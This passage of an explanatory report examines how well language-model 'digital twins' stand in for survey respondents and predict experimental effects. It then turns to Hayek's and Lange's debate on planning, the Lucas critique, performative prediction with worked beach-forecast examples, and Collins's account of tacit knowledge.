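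Laboratories can also use the results to improve the simulator, as Yang recommends. *PRAXIS-VirtualCell* describes one such project, Virtual Yeast, which divides a yeast cell into modules, uses language models to coordinate specialised tools for each, and runs new experiments to check and correct the predictions.

A faster loop still depends on reading the results correctly. The A-Lab's robots ran real experiments, but in 2024 the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the lab's X-ray data and concluded that it had not discovered any new materials. They argued that the software had misread many of the patterns, and that about two-thirds of the supposedly new compounds were probably known ones whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the calculations had assumed.

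## Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

An automated laboratory can run more experiments on demand, but people have to agree to take part. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) estimate in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that only 0.5–2% of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and text messages and complete an interview. Pollsters and market researchers have therefore begun using language models to answer in people's place.

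### From a short description to a digital twin

The simplest method is to describe a person and have the model answer as that person. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) gives the example of a 37-year-old married man in Tennessee with one child, 14 years of education and a job in manufacturing. The model predicts whether he owns or rents his home. To learn about a country, researchers repeat this with many descriptions whose ages, incomes and other traits match the census.

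If the model gives only the most likely answer each time, the sample will be too uniform. Suppose 60% of men like the one in Tennessee own their homes. A model that answers "own" for all of them would produce a sample in which 100% are homeowners. Morris and colleagues instead asked the model for the probability of every possible answer, such as a 65% chance that a person approves of the president, a 30% chance that he disapproves and a 5% chance that he doesn't know.

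A digital twin uses much more information about one real person. For *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, spending and background. People took almost two and a half hours on average to answer, and the model received all their answers, about 128,000 characters, before each new question. Other twins are built from long interviews.

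Developers can also train the model further on real answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues did this with 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for new studies came 36% closer to the spread of real answers.

The kettle company might use simulated people to find out whether a particular customer would buy its kettle, what share of adults would buy it at $40, how much a two-year guarantee would raise that share, or how sales would change once customers read each other's reviews. A model can answer one of these questions well and the others badly.

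### Predicting one person's answer

Peng and colleagues ran 19 studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and compared each person's answers with the twin's. They measured accuracy as

1 − |real answer − twin's answer| / length of the scale

Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer is to the real person's. On a scale from 0 to 10, a twin that answers 5 for someone who answers 7 is 80% accurate. The twins averaged 75%, only 12 points above the 63% that random answers scored. The same model did about as well when it was given only 14 demographic facts about each person.

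The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20, so the twins captured little of how people differ. High accuracy and low correlation can go together. If nearly everyone rates a kettle between 6 and 8, a model that always predicts 7 is rarely far off, but it doesn't distinguish keen shoppers from reluctant ones. Extra personal detail mainly helped the twins capture these differences. In the most striking case, it raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but the accuracy only from 89% to 91%.

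A correlation of 0.20 still has some value, because to match it with conventional machine learning, researchers would have had to run each study on about 180 real people first. In a similar comparison for facts about people's lives, Gao and colleagues found that a language model predicted home ownership as well as a conventional program trained on about 600 people, but hourly wages only as well as one trained on about 20.

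More data about a person doesn't always make their behavior easier to predict. Aaru, a company that sells simulations of people, tried to predict what Donald Trump and Jerome Powell would do. Its co-founder Ned Koh said it failed, despite decades of public statements from both men (Roytburg, 2026, *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients*).

### Measuring what a population thinks now

Many of the mistakes about individuals are in the same direction, so they don't fully cancel out when a pollster averages the answers. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average. Asking eight to ten real people would have estimated the human average about as accurately. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 measures.

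*SimBench*, which combines 20 datasets on human behaviour, likewise found that the best models were only modestly accurate. Training a model to follow instructions, which is meant to make it a better assistant, improved its predictions where most people agree but made them worse where people differ.

A test by Pew Research Center, a major polling organisation, gave worse results. In September 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* compared three of Pew's surveys of American adults with digital twins run on Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated percentages were wrong by 12 points on average. A random sample of 11 people would be off by about the same amount on an evenly divided question.

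Pew Research Center reports that the twins put Trump's approval at 46% in both January and April 2026, while real approval fell from 37% to 34%. Outdated knowledge probably doesn't fully explain the error, because Pew's polls already had approval down to 40% in April 2025, and Anthropic says the model's knowledge is reliable up to May 2025. Most of the error came from simulated Republicans, 88% of whom approved of Trump in April 2026, compared with 69% of real Republicans.

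The twins often turned a common view within a group into a nearly universal one. Pew Research Center found that 97% of simulated Hispanic adults expected to follow the football World Cup, compared with 42% of real ones. Similarly, 86% of simulated Democrats said billionaires are bad for the country, but only 45% of real Democrats did. The twins could also understate a party's usual position. About two-thirds of real Republicans said it was acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces at work, but only about a third of simulated ones did.

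Pew ran the model at a low reasoning setting, and stronger models have appeared since. Morris and colleagues tried harder to make the method work. They work with Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome, but their best system did much better than Pew's. The system started with 1,000 profiles from census records and used about 15,000 recent interviews to assign each a party, a past vote and other attitudes. GPT-5.4 then estimated the probability of each answer.

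The system's average error on 16 questions was 6.6 points. The error was 2.1 points on Trump's approval, close to that of a real poll of 1,000 people, but 12.8 points on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela. The system did best where a person's party almost determines the answer. Its information about parties came from recent interviews with real people, so it depended on the kind of survey it might replace.

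This system also made Democrats and Republicans seem more moderate than they are, whereas Pew's twins tended to exaggerate the differences between them. A company therefore can't fix both errors with one standard correction.

Simulating more people doesn't help much either. When Morris and colleagues went from 500 simulated people to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. According to Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026), a project led by Harvard and MIT has created 8.3 billion AI personas, roughly one for every person alive. Even that many won't correct a mistaken view of Republicans if they all share it.

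### Predicting the effect of a change

Simulated people have done much better at predicting treatment effects. In July 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues published a test in *Nature* that covered 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, GPT-4 received each experiment's design, its answer scales and profiles of invented participants, and simulated their responses. The predicted effect was the difference between the average simulated answers in two conditions.

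The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. A 2024 draft of the study, based on nearly the same experiments, reported a correlation of 0.85. GPT-4 did about as well as people's pooled forecasts, and it did well even on studies that were not yet public when its training data ended. But the economist Steve Bickley points out that its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Human forecasters exaggerate too, and combining their forecasts with the model's was more accurate than using either alone.

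A model that doubles every effect still ranks the effects in the right order. It might predict that a guarantee will raise interest in a kettle by 8 points and that a free filter will raise it by 4, when the real increases are 4 and 2. The company would choose the better offer but might spend too much on it.

A panel can be wrong about opinion and still be useful for this purpose, because subtraction removes any error that both conditions share. The reverse can happen too, as in this invented example of the share of shoppers who would buy a kettle:

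| | Without guarantee | With guarantee | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real shoppers | 30% | 34% | +4 points |
| Simulated panel A | 50% | 58% | +8 points |
| Simulated panel B | 31% | 29% | −2 points |

Panel A would fail a test like Pew's, but it correctly shows that the guarantee helps. If the company relied on Panel B, it would drop a guarantee that works, even though that panel is never more than five points off.

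*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) reports real cases like panel B. Li and Ji simulated 59,508 participants in an experiment across 62 countries that tested 11 ways of changing people's views and behaviour on climate change. The simulation predicted individual people's answers almost as accurately as ordinary statistical models fitted to data. But its estimates of treatment effects were off by roughly 9 points, compared with 4 for the statistical models.

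Making simulated answers more realistic could make the predicted effect of an intervention less accurate. Li and Ji chose the prompt whose answers best matched those of people who had received no intervention, which is the only check a company could make before running an experiment. That prompt increased the error in the predicted effect in eight of nine comparisons. A different prompt, which asked the models to reason from a theory of how values and beliefs lead to action, reduced the error in eight of nine, but the same check would not have reliably selected it.

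Simulated people also acted on their beliefs more consistently than real people did. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 among simulated ones with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt based on the theory. A simulated shopper who approves of an energy-saving kettle may therefore be far too likely to buy it. Li and Ji used small, older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so newer ones may make smaller errors. There is still reason to test effects directly, because realistic answers do not guarantee that the differences between them are correct.

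Effects that depend on circumstances, which researchers call interactions, are harder to predict. For example, a guarantee might persuade older shoppers but not younger ones. In a study of 154 psychology experiments described in *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. In the *Nature* study, GPT-4 was also less accurate on a separate set of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, although it did about as well as experts' pooled predictions.

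### Forecasting without role-play

A language model can also predict the result of an experiment without simulating individual people. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, found that GPT-4 could predict the results of one large study as well as 119 experts. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave newer models the research plans for economics studies, almost all of them randomised trials, and asked for the size of each effect. The results came out only after each model's stated knowledge cutoff.

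The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a benchmark that always predicted the average effect in the other papers. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so these errors would be about 2.7 and 4.1 points. The benchmark did fairly well because most effects were small.

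Vivalt also estimated how far the forecasts were from the true effects, by removing the random error in the published results. Astra's average squared error was then 0.0145. A simple experiment with *n* people in each of two groups has an expected squared error of 2/*n* on the same scale. By this measure, a forecast was on average as accurate as an experiment with about 140 people in each group. Always predicting no effect would have been as accurate as an experiment with about 50 people in each group.

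The models also gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty. Each forecast came with a range that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models the actual figure was 75–83%. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a company could use the ranges to decide which experiments it most needs to run.

Some results may have been in the models' training data, though Vivalt checked for this in several ways, and the models still beat the benchmark after Vivalt removed the papers they had predicted best. Selection is a bigger limitation, because Vivalt could match only 1,459 of 14,103 possible questions well enough to a published result. The sample also favours studies with detailed plans, which may be easier to predict.

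Claude Opus 4.6, which did so badly in Pew's test, was nearly as accurate as Astra in Vivalt's. Pew had the model reproduce the level of current opinion by simulating hundreds of separate characters. Vivalt asked it for the difference between two groups, and it could draw directly on what it had learned about past experiments, including how often interventions do very little. Vivalt's results therefore show that language models have learned a lot about treatment effects, but not that simulated people behave like real ones.

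### Simulating a group

When people respond to one another, a simulator has to predict how each person's choices affect everyone else's. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro et al., 2026) repeated a large human experiment using language models in place of people. In one version, 625 players on a grid chose each round whether to cooperate with their four neighbours. If two neighbours both cooperated, each earned 7 points. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other earned 10. If neither cooperated, both got nothing.

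The researchers tried nine models, which produced very different levels of cooperation. They continued with a version of Llama 4, the model closest to the human data. Its cooperation fell at first and then levelled off, as people's did. Some of this agreement was to be expected, because the researchers had picked the model for its similarity to the human data.

The individual simulated players looked less human. On the grid, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between players. The simulated players averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of only 7 points. They also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. Making a fifth of the simulated players choose at random improved the match in some respects but did not correct these responses.

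A simulation like this may fail when someone changes the rules. To learn how kettle reviews affect later buyers, the company needs simulated shoppers who respond to reviews as people do, and matching last year's sales curve doesn't show that they will. People may also change their behaviour once they hear a prediction about it. Huxiu describes simulated societies in which agents fell in love, married and began to suspect that they lived in a simulation. The designers had not planned this, but that doesn't show that real people would behave the same way.

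### What Simile and Aaru claim

Two young companies have raised large sums to sell simulated people. Simile, which grew out of research at Stanford, was valued at $2 billion in July 2026. In *The Simulation Company*, Simile says it is developing a model that predicts human behaviour "in any situation". It interviewed a representative sample of 1,000 people for two hours each and, with the polling company Gallup, added data from a few million more. The pharmacy chain CVS used 400,000 of Simile's simulated people, or "twins", to work out how to get patients to take their medicine, according to The Next Web's *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (2026).

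Simile says its answers are 85–99% accurate, depending on the group. How much this means depends on how the company measures accuracy and what it compares the result with. In the study by Peng and colleagues, random answers scored 63%. Simile's founders earlier reported 85% accuracy for twins based on interviews, but they calculated this relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. For example, if a person repeats their own answers 80% of the time and the twin matches them 68% of the time, the twin's relative accuracy is 85%.

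Aaru has published more detail about one test. The consulting firm EY spent six months surveying 3,600 wealthy investors in more than 30 markets, and Aaru simulated the survey in a day without seeing the results. On 53 questions, the simulated percentages differed from the real ones by an average of 7.1 points. That figure is believable, because Morris and colleagues got 6.6 points with their own system. But the error is large, since a random sample of about 30 people would do as well on an evenly divided question.

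Aaru and its partner EY emphasise a median correlation of 0.90. This is a Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of real investors choose answers A, B, C and D, and the simulated figures are 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%. The Spearman correlation is a perfect 1, although the figure for A is off by 30 percentage points. High correlations between average answers are also fairly easy to get. GPT-4 reached 0.85 when it predicted people's average answers to a personality questionnaire based on an astrology textbook, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*.

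Aaru's best argument is that people often don't do what they say they will, so a survey isn't the ground truth. In EY's survey, 82% of heirs said they would keep their parents' financial adviser. Aaru's simulation predicted 43%, and industry studies put the real figure at 20–30%. The simulation was closer than the survey to the real figure, though still well above it. But Aaru chose this example in hindsight, and Li and Ji found that their models made larger errors about behaviour than about attitudes.

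Elections are a better check because the results are public. Roytburg reports that Aaru's simulation of New York's mayoral primary came within 2,000 votes of the final count, out of nearly 2 million. Huxiu notes that Aaru got the 2024 presidential election wrong. One success and one failure are too few to judge its general accuracy.

The independent tests described here used other systems, so they don't settle how good either company's product is. The trade publication CMOtech UK reports a favourable result for a rival, Electric Twin, whose simulated people agreed with human panels on most of what a study tested. It also reports that conventional online samples can themselves be unstable. Aaru invites potential clients to give it an old survey and compare its answers with the known results. This is a sensible test if the results were never public and the next question resembles the old ones.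 Morris and colleagues' experience with Venezuela suggests that simulated answers may be much less accurate on a new topic.

### Combining simulated and real answers

A company doesn't have to choose between simulated and real people. It can use a few real answers to correct many simulated ones, with a method that statisticians call prediction-powered inference. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, give the estimate as

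*w* × (average simulated answer of *N* people) + average of (real answer − *w* × simulated answer) for *n* other people

where *w* is the weight given to the simulation.

Suppose 10,000 twins rate a new kettle 6.0 out of 10 on average. The company also asks 200 real shoppers, who average 4.5, while their own twins average 5.8. With *w* = 1, the estimate is 6.0 + (4.5 − 5.8) = 4.7. The twins rate the kettle too high, but the excess is in both the 6.0 and the 5.8, so it cancels out. The estimate is slightly above 4.5 because these 200 shoppers' twins gave lower ratings than the twins overall, which suggests that these shoppers like the kettle less than the average shopper does.

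This removes the bias whatever the quality of the twins, but it saves money only if the twins can tell people apart. Let *r* be the correlation between real and simulated answers. If real and simulated answers vary equally and there are very many twins, the variance of the estimate is proportional to

1 + *w*² − 2*wr*

which is smallest when *w* = *r*, where it equals 1 − *r*². Without twins it would be 1. The number of real people needed for the same precision therefore falls by *r*². At a correlation of 0.2, the saving is 4%, so the company needs 960 people instead of 1,000. At 0.7 it is 49%, or 510 people. If there are only as many twins as real respondents, the saving is half as large.

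The weight matters a lot when the twins predict real people poorly. With a correlation of 0.2 and *w* = 1, the variance is 1.6, so the company would need 60% more real people than if it ignored the twins.

For a treatment effect, the correlation that matters is the one within each condition. If everyone likes the kettle more with a guarantee, and so do all the twins, this shared change doesn't help predict which shoppers are keener than others. Wang and colleagues examined 12 experiments with the same people that Peng and colleagues studied, using twins run on GPT-4.1-mini. In one, the twins' effect was 0.94 standard deviations and the human effect was 0.76, a fairly good match. But the correlation within conditions was 0.003, so the twins could replace almost none of the human participants.

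The median correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones was 0.028, which would reduce the number of participants needed by less than one in a thousand. The highest was 0.26, which would reduce it by about 7%, even though the twins got the direction of the effect wrong in that experiment. The twins can still help because the real answers correct the average, and the twins are used only to estimate who differs from it. The reduction is the square of the correlation, so researchers would need a correlation of about 0.32 to leave out a tenth of the participants. They would also have to estimate the correlation from the real answers they collect, which is unreliable in a small sample.

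The real respondents must also come from the population that the company wants to know about, and the correction has to be recent. In January 2026, Pew's twins overstated Trump's approval by 9 points. Subtracting 9 points from their April figure of 46% would have given 37%, much closer to the true 34%. But it would have shown no change since January, missing the 3-point drop that a pollster would have wanted to detect.

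van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between real participants and predictions. The cost of the twins belongs in that budget too. If a real answer costs $5, a correlation of 0.2 saves about $200 on a survey of 1,000 people. Each of Peng and colleagues' twins began with almost two and a half hours of a real person's time, so twins like these would have to serve in a great many surveys before they paid for themselves.

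## Can a model foresee reactions that do not exist yet?

Real answers can correct simulated ones only if people have answers to give. Suppose the company invents a kettle that cools boiled water to 80 °C for green tea. Shoppers who have never seen one may not know whether they want it, and some may start drinking green tea only because they own it. Shoppers also react to what the company does, for example by waiting for a discount they have learned to expect. More past data doesn't solve either problem if the preference or reaction has never occurred.

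### Knowledge scattered among millions of people

Economists have argued about a version of this question since 1920, when Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not plan its economy rationally. If the state owns every factory and mine, nobody buys or sells machines and raw materials, so these have no market prices. Planners then can't tell whether a steel kettle takes more valuable resources to make than a copper one. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything left over. This became known as the socialist calculation debate.

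Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that planners could find the best plan by logic if they had every fact about resources, techniques and people's wants, but that these facts are scattered among millions of people. For example, a shipper knows which cargo ships are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle this week. Such knowledge soon goes out of date, and much of it is lost when statisticians group together items that differ in quality and location.

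Hayek answered that prices pass on the little that each person needs to know. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and its users buy less. They don't have to know whether the price rose because a mine closed or because someone found a new use for tin.

*Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (2013) gives this idea partial mathematical support. It compares systems in which everyone simultaneously sends a single message to a planner with systems in which people can reply to one another. In some cases, the second kind needs exponentially less information. Suppose a factory needs the price of one part from a supplier that stocks a million. If both must report to the planner simultaneously, the supplier has to send all million prices because it doesn't know which part the factory needs. If the factory can message the supplier first, it needs only 20 bits to name the part (2²⁰ is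 just over a million), and the supplier sends back one price. This is a reason to prefer exchanging messages to collecting data once. It doesn't settle the choice between markets and planners, since Lange's board would also adjust its prices in response to what factories and shoppers did.

### Can computers do the work of prices?

By the 1960s Lange thought a computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell later proposed using modern computers to plan a whole economy in physical quantities. But faster computing doesn't resolve Hayek's main objection, which was about getting the facts to the planner.

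Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this objection too. Detailed sales data can now tell Walmart's headquarters things that only a local shopkeeper used to know, and AI systems can take in far more of it than any manager could. Their model has *N* local managers and a headquarters that can keep track of *K* of them. Central control is sure to be more efficient if

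*c* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *a*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

Here *c* is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and *a* is the share of that value the manager could produce without headquarters. With 100 shops and *a* = 0.5, *c* has to be about 6 if headquarters can follow only 25 shops, but just over 1.5 is enough if AI lets it follow all 100.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* (2025), a comment on their work, the economist Avi Goldfarb points out that knowledge can also move the other way. For example, a restaurant owner who uses AI to forecast demand as well as a large chain does no longer needs the chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one company supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. He seems right, because Walmart plans inside a market. It pays prices set by other people's choices, and it finds out quickly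 when a rival does something better.

A simulated comparison of the two systems has not settled the matter either. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with a market in artificial economies of 150 industries, scoring each on unmet needs, inequality, corruption and other problems. The planner did better in all ten of the main economies, with an average loss of 0.10 against 0.31 for the market. But Fernández Salguero shows that the design favoured the planner. Only the planner used a table of what each industry needs from the others. About 41% of industries in a typical economy had no firm, and the program fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. Innovation appeared only as a penalty in the score, so neither system could invent a product.

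### Preferences that form as people choose

Half-empty ships exist whether or not a planner has heard of them, so better data collection could in principle find them. It could not find a taste for green tea that starts with a new kettle, because that taste does not exist until people have the kettle. In a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (translated in 2002), Hayek argued that competition is worth having only because nobody knows its results in advance. In his view, people find out by competing even which things count as goods and how valuable they are. Reed draws on Hayek in *The Goodhart Singularity*.

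The economist James Buchanan argued in *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982) that people don't know what they will choose until they are choosing. It would therefore be logically impossible for a planner to know their choices in advance, unless people had no free will. Buchanan was replying to a common claim among economists that an all-knowing planner could copy the results of a market, which assumes that people already have a complete set of preferences.

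A reaction can be predictable before it exists. A friend can often guess what someone will order before that person has opened the menu, and in Vivalt's study, AI models made useful forecasts of economics experiments whose results came out only later. How much existing data can help depends on what determines the reaction. If shoppers' incomes and habits largely decide whether they will pay $200 for a kettle, the data may contain most of the answer. But when sales depend on which early buyers happen to praise the kettle to their friends, the data can't include that praise because it hasn't happened yet. Lange himself noted that the television industry created the demand for television sets, and not the reverse.

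Hayek accepted that theory can predict the general pattern of a market's results, but not particular events. Similarly, a forecaster might correctly predict that some new kitchen gadget will catch on next year without knowing which one. Hayek also said that nobody can test how well competition works in the cases that matter, because nobody knows what else people could have discovered. His strongest claims are therefore much harder to check than a sales forecast, which a company can write down before the launch and compare with what people buy.

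### People change their behaviour when a policy changes

The second problem, known as the Lucas critique, arises even when people's preferences stay the same. The economist Robert Lucas described it in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern called the Phillips curve. Forecasting models built on past data implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

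Lucas explained why this might fail. When the price of kettles rises, a kettle maker can't tell at first whether people want more kettles or all prices are going up. It puts the rise down partly to demand and makes more kettles. If inflation is higher than expected, firms throughout the economy make the same mistake and total output rises. In simplified form,

output above trend = *b* × (inflation − expected inflation)

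Suppose *b* is 0.5, both sides of the equation are in per cent, and everyone expects inflation of 2%. If inflation reaches 4% one year, output is 1% above trend, and a model fitted to many such years will forecast well. If the government then adopts a policy of 4% inflation every year, firms come to expect it, and the output gain becomes 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic, *b* itself falls, because firms learn to attribute price rises to general inflation.

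The model was accurate about the past but would still have misled the government. Lucas concluded that a model's success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can predict the effects of a new policy, because people change how they make decisions when the policy changes.

Lucas calculated how a tax credit for firms that buy machines would affect investment. Firms that expect the credit to be temporary hurry to buy before it ends. If they expect such credits to last a year on average, with five years between them, a credit raises investment roughly 4.5 times as much as one they expect to be permanent.

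Even a good experiment can fail to show how people will react later. A shop that tests a $30 price for its kettles in a few randomly chosen weeks learns only what a brief discount does. Some of the extra buyers would have bought a kettle the next month anyway. If the shop makes $30 its permanent price, it may sell far fewer than the trial suggested.

### A forecast that empties the beach

A forecast can change behaviour without any change of policy. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, if a bank thinks a borrower is likely to default, it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) discusses systems that warn schools which pupils may drop out.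 If the warnings lead to help that works, the predictions turn out wrong.

Suppose 80% of a small town goes to the beach on hot Saturdays. A model learns this from past attendance, and the town starts publishing its forecast. People who dislike crowds now stay away when the forecast is high, so the share who go is

0.8 − 0.5*f*

where *f* is the published forecast. Publishing 0.8 brings only 0.4 of the town to the beach. If the town retrains the model on that result and publishes 0.4, then 0.6 turn up. The next forecasts are 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.525. They are closing in on the one forecast that comes true once people have heard it, which is the solution of *f* = 0.8 − 0.5*f*, or about 0.53.

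Perdomo and colleagues call a model with this property *performatively stable*. Let *D*(*m*) be the data that people produce when model *m* is in use. A model *m*\* is stable if, for every other model *m*,

E[loss of *m*\* on *D*(*m*\*)] ≤ E[loss of *m* on *D*(*m*\*)]

In words, no other model would do better on the data that *m*\* itself brings about, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

They also prove when repeated retraining is sure to reach such a model. Let *s* be the furthest that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. Let *γ* be the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and *β* the fastest that the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

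*s* < *γ*/*β*

For a forecast of one number, scored by its squared error, *γ* and *β* are equal, so the condition requires the reaction's slope to be between −1 and 1. In the beach example the slope is −0.5, so each error is half the size of the previous one and in the opposite direction.

If the slope were −1.2, the town could still publish a forecast that comes true, about 0.36, but retraining would not reach it. Starting from 0.4, the forecasts would run 0.32, 0.42, 0.30, 0.44 and 0.27, moving further from 0.36 each time until they alternated between nobody going to the beach and 80% of the town going.

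Smaller corrections can fix this. If the town publishes the average of its last forecast and the last turnout, its forecast goes from 0.4 to 0.36 and then stays very close to the right answer. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes methods that similarly use several earlier rounds of training instead of just the latest. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves more generally that a model converges to stability if it is updated as new data arrives and its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

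*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can settle on a stable model that is also the worst one available. Suppose a kettle company spends *x* on advertising and earns *x* times the public's interest, minus a cost of *x*²/2. Interest is 0.8 times whatever the company spends. Each season the company assumes that interest will stay at last season's level, so it sets its budget equal to that level to maximize its expected profit. The budget falls from 10 to 8, then to 6.4, and eventually to almost nothing, as does the profit. The company would have made 30 every season by continuing to spend 10.

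Sometimes several different forecasts would each come true if made. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes an AI system that predicts share prices for investors who act on its predictions. If it forecasts a fall, they sell and the price falls. A forecast of a rise might also have come true. Scoring such a system on accuracy does not reward it for picking the outcome that is better for people.

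### Can a model learn the reaction too?

A model can include people's reactions. Economists do this with equilibrium models, which calculate a result that still holds after everyone has responded to it. A forecaster who knew the beach's slope could publish 0.53 on the first day. This works best where people have clear aims, few options and plenty of practice, such as commuters choosing between two roads. Lucas thought it could work for economic policy if the government followed a fixed rule that everyone understood, because people's responses would then be regular enough to estimate from past data. He didn't think it could work for arbitrary, unannounced changes. An equilibrium model is also little help with the green-tea kettle, because nobody yet knows what shoppers will want from it.

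Another option is to let simulated people react to the model, much as AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scores loan applicants. They started from real credit records and let the applicants change some details, such as how many credit lines they had open, with a penalty that grew with the square of the change. The bank then retrained its model, the applicants adjusted again, and so on. A simulation like this can reveal loopholes in a scoring rule before real applicants find them. But the applicants followed a formula the researchers had chosen, so the simulation couldn't show how strongly real people would respond. Although self-play is enough in chess, somebody has to check simulated applicants or shoppers against real ones.

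The third source of help is past reactions to similar things. This is the most practical approach when there are many comparable cases, as with discounts on ordinary kettles. It is weakest when something is the first of its kind. Lucas doubted that anyone could work out exactly how firms had interpreted an American tax credit introduced in 1962, because the policy was so new.

The records also have to include people's reactions to forecasts. A thousand Saturdays from before the town published forecasts would tell it nothing about the slope, because −0.5 and −1.2 fit the 80% attendance on those days equally well. Even records of days with a forecast may not be enough. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) proves that if the facts behind a prediction completely determine it, the effect of the prediction can't in general be separated from the effect of those facts.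 A town that publishes high forecasts only on sunny days can't tell the effect of the forecast from the effect of the sunshine, and the shop that cut its price only in holiday weeks has the same problem.

The town could measure how attendance responds to its forecasts by adding a small random amount to some of them. If raising the forecast by 10 points lowers attendance by 5 points on average, the slope is −0.5. A neighbouring town's slope would be a reasonable first guess, but the town should still run this test, because the retraining routine that stops the swings at a slope of −0.5 would cause them at −1.2.

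## What do organisations know that their records leave out?

A company's records leave out people's future reactions, which haven't happened yet, and anything nobody has written down. At the kettle company, a factory worker may feel that a lid is about to jam, and everyone in sales may know which retailer will fight any price rise. A simulation built from the company's documents and databases would include neither.

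Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, or cannot. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi was mainly interested in the process of knowing, according to Henry in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*. The sociologist Harry Collins asked what stops people from telling. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he explains that in some cases the obstacle is only circumstance, such as when someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise that anybody else needs the information. Collins calls this *relational* tacit knowledge, and people can write it down once somebody asks the right question. The factory staff in von Hippel and Tyre's study had this kind of knowledge, since they knew that circuit boards came in several colours but not that the designers would care.

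*Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body. For example, a cyclist can balance without being able to explain how. Collins thinks physics could completely explain how cyclists balance, but that people can't calculate fast enough to ride by the rules, according to *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026).

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but how far a loaf may differ from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on the standards of the people who make and eat bread. Collins sees no foreseeable way to write such knowledge down, though he doesn't rule out that a genius will one day find one.

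Most skilled work involves all three, and each needs a different remedy. The kettle company can interview its sales team and film its factory workers' hands. If Collins is right, it can learn a community's standards only by having someone take part in the community.

### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a powerful new gas laser, the TEA laser, which it had kept secret for two years. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and later at the North American laboratories they had learned from. Several of the scientists had tried to build one using only written sources, but none had succeeded.

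The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

Secrecy explains part of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always includes enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for others to do it. Another scientist said he told visitors the truth, "but not the whole truth". He and others answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and the visitors didn't know what to ask.

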